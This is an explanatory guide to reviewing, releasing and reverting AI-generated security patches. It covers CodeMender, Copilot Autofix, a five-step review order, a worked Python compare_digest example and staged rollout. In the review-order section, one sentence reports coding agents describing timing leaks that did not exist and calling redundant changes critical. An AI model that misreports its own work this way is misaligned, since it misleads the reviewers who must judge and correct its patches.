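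In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the system builds each patch in isolation and checks that it stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Google engineers then review the patch, but only "as a temporary measure" while the service is in beta. The announcement doesn't give the share of patches the engineers reject, which would show how much human review still contributes. For now, the service covers only memory errors in C and C++, where a crash provides a clear first test.

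Project Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with expert review and, according to OpenAI, keeps maintainers "in control of what lands". GitHub's Copilot Autofix suggests one fix and leaves the user to review and apply it. An agent version checks its work by rerunning the CodeQL static analyser, but GitHub warns that this can't confirm fixes for alerts from custom rules or CodeQL's extended security rules.

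Waiting for an expert is also risky, because attackers can use a known flaw until the fix arrives. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of those projects, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of such maintainers' time than they save.

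If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it is reasonable to release a narrow patch that stops the known attack, once someone has checked it for new flaws and broken functions. In 1Password's trial, patches left the old flaw open far more often than they added a new one, and an incomplete patch usually leaves users no worse off than before, unless everyone believes the problem is solved. The project should therefore call the patch a mitigation and keep the report open until a full review is done. Where possible, switching off the vulnerable feature is safer and gives the reviewers more time.

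### A review order

The order matters because a plausible patch can shape what the reviewer thinks the problem was.

1. **State the root cause in your own words before you read the diff.** Name the line that first goes wrong or the check that is missing, and say what an attacker controls. If you can't, ask for more evidence.
2. **List every path to the flaw.** Search the project for other callers and other copies of the operation. Then open the diff and mark the paths it covers.
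3. **Look for removed checks and new errors.** Read the deleted lines first and find a reason for each. Then work out what the new code does when it fails, and whether its caller refuses the request or carries on.
4. **Ask what an outsider can now observe.** Compare the status codes, messages and response times for different kinds of refusal. The flaw in OpenSSL's repair for Lucky Thirteen showed itself through a different error message.
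5. **Require a test that fails without the fix.** Run it on the old code yourself, and ask for one for each path on your list.

Reviewers should read the model's description of the patch last and check its claims, because coding agents have described timing leaks that didn't exist and called redundant changes critical. If the patch is too large to review this way, reviewers should send it back and ask for the repair alone. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 51% of reviewers said they put off very large AI-written changes that nobody had divided into clear parts.

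### The order applied to one line

Suppose a model proposes this change to a Python service:

```diff
- if headers.get("X-Api-Key") != API_KEY:
+ if not hmac.compare_digest(headers.get("X-Api-Key"), API_KEY):
      return refuse(401)
```

The root cause is the early exit in `!=`. A search for `API_KEY` finds a second comparison in the WebSocket connection code, which the patch doesn't change.

The patch removes no explicit check, and the `not` keeps the meaning of the condition. But `compare_digest` raises an error if the header is missing or contains a non-ASCII character such as `é`. The old line returned a 401 response in both cases. The client would now probably get a server error instead, and if some outer code catches the error and continues, the service could let the request through.

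A test that sends one correct and one wrong key passes with or without the fix, because the old line also returned the right answer. To fail without the fix, a test has to check that the program calls `compare_digest`, just as Django's tests count calls to the password hasher. A test that omits the header passes on the old code and fails on the new. The reviewer should send the patch back and ask for a version that handles missing and non-ASCII keys and covers both comparisons.

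### Choosing a reviewer by type of flaw

When Rahman and colleagues asked for team rules on AI-written changes, a third of the 171 usable answers proposed matching the evidence to the type of change. For security fixes, a team could start with these rules:

| Flaw | Evidence to require | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error with a reproducible crash | Variant triggers and a comparison of outputs | A maintainer who knows the component |
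| Injection | Proof that hostile text can't reach the dangerous operation | A maintainer who knows that operation |
| Login or access control | The expected answer for every role and endpoint | The person who decides the permissions |
| Secret comparison or other cryptography | Call-count tests, or timing tests on the released build | Someone with experience of timing leaks |

Automatic checks help most in the first row, because crashes are easy to detect. In the third, a test can't determine who should have access, so somebody with authority has to decide. If a small project has nobody suitable for the last row, it can require a standard library function and refuse custom comparison code.

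### Staged release and reverting

A team that runs its own service can first send a small share of traffic to the patched version and compare its refusals, errors and response times with those of the old version. This catches fixes that reject valid input. If a patch wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n requests is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is 37% after 1,000 requests and 5% after 3,000. Rare kinds of request need a separate count, because 3,000 ordinary logins don't test how the patch handles accounts that sign in another way.

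A trial release that runs without problems can't replace the review, because ordinary traffic won't show that an attack path is still open or that a comparison leaks timing information. The trial also has to be short, because servers still running the old version remain vulnerable and a public patch shows attackers where to look. A library's developers can't stage a release this way, since other people decide when to install it, so they need to do more testing beforehand.

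Before the release, the team should agree on what would make it revert the patch and who can decide. Reverting restores the old vulnerability, so the team also needs a temporary defence, such as disabling the feature or limiting it to an internal network. In 2013, Ubuntu withdrew its fix for Lucky Thirteen because the fix was breaking connections. That was defensible, because the attack was difficult and the failures affected users immediately.

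Reverting to old code can also bring back old bugs, as the Linux kernel's maintainers found when they fixed Copy Fail by reverting an earlier change. If the patch changes stored data, such as the format of password hashes, the old version may not be able to read records written since the release. The team should test the rollback on a copy of the data.

Reverting a faulty patch doesn't undo what happened while it was running. If the patch could have let people in without a valid key, the team should check the access logs and end any sessions opened in that period. If it could have exposed the key itself, the team should replace the key.
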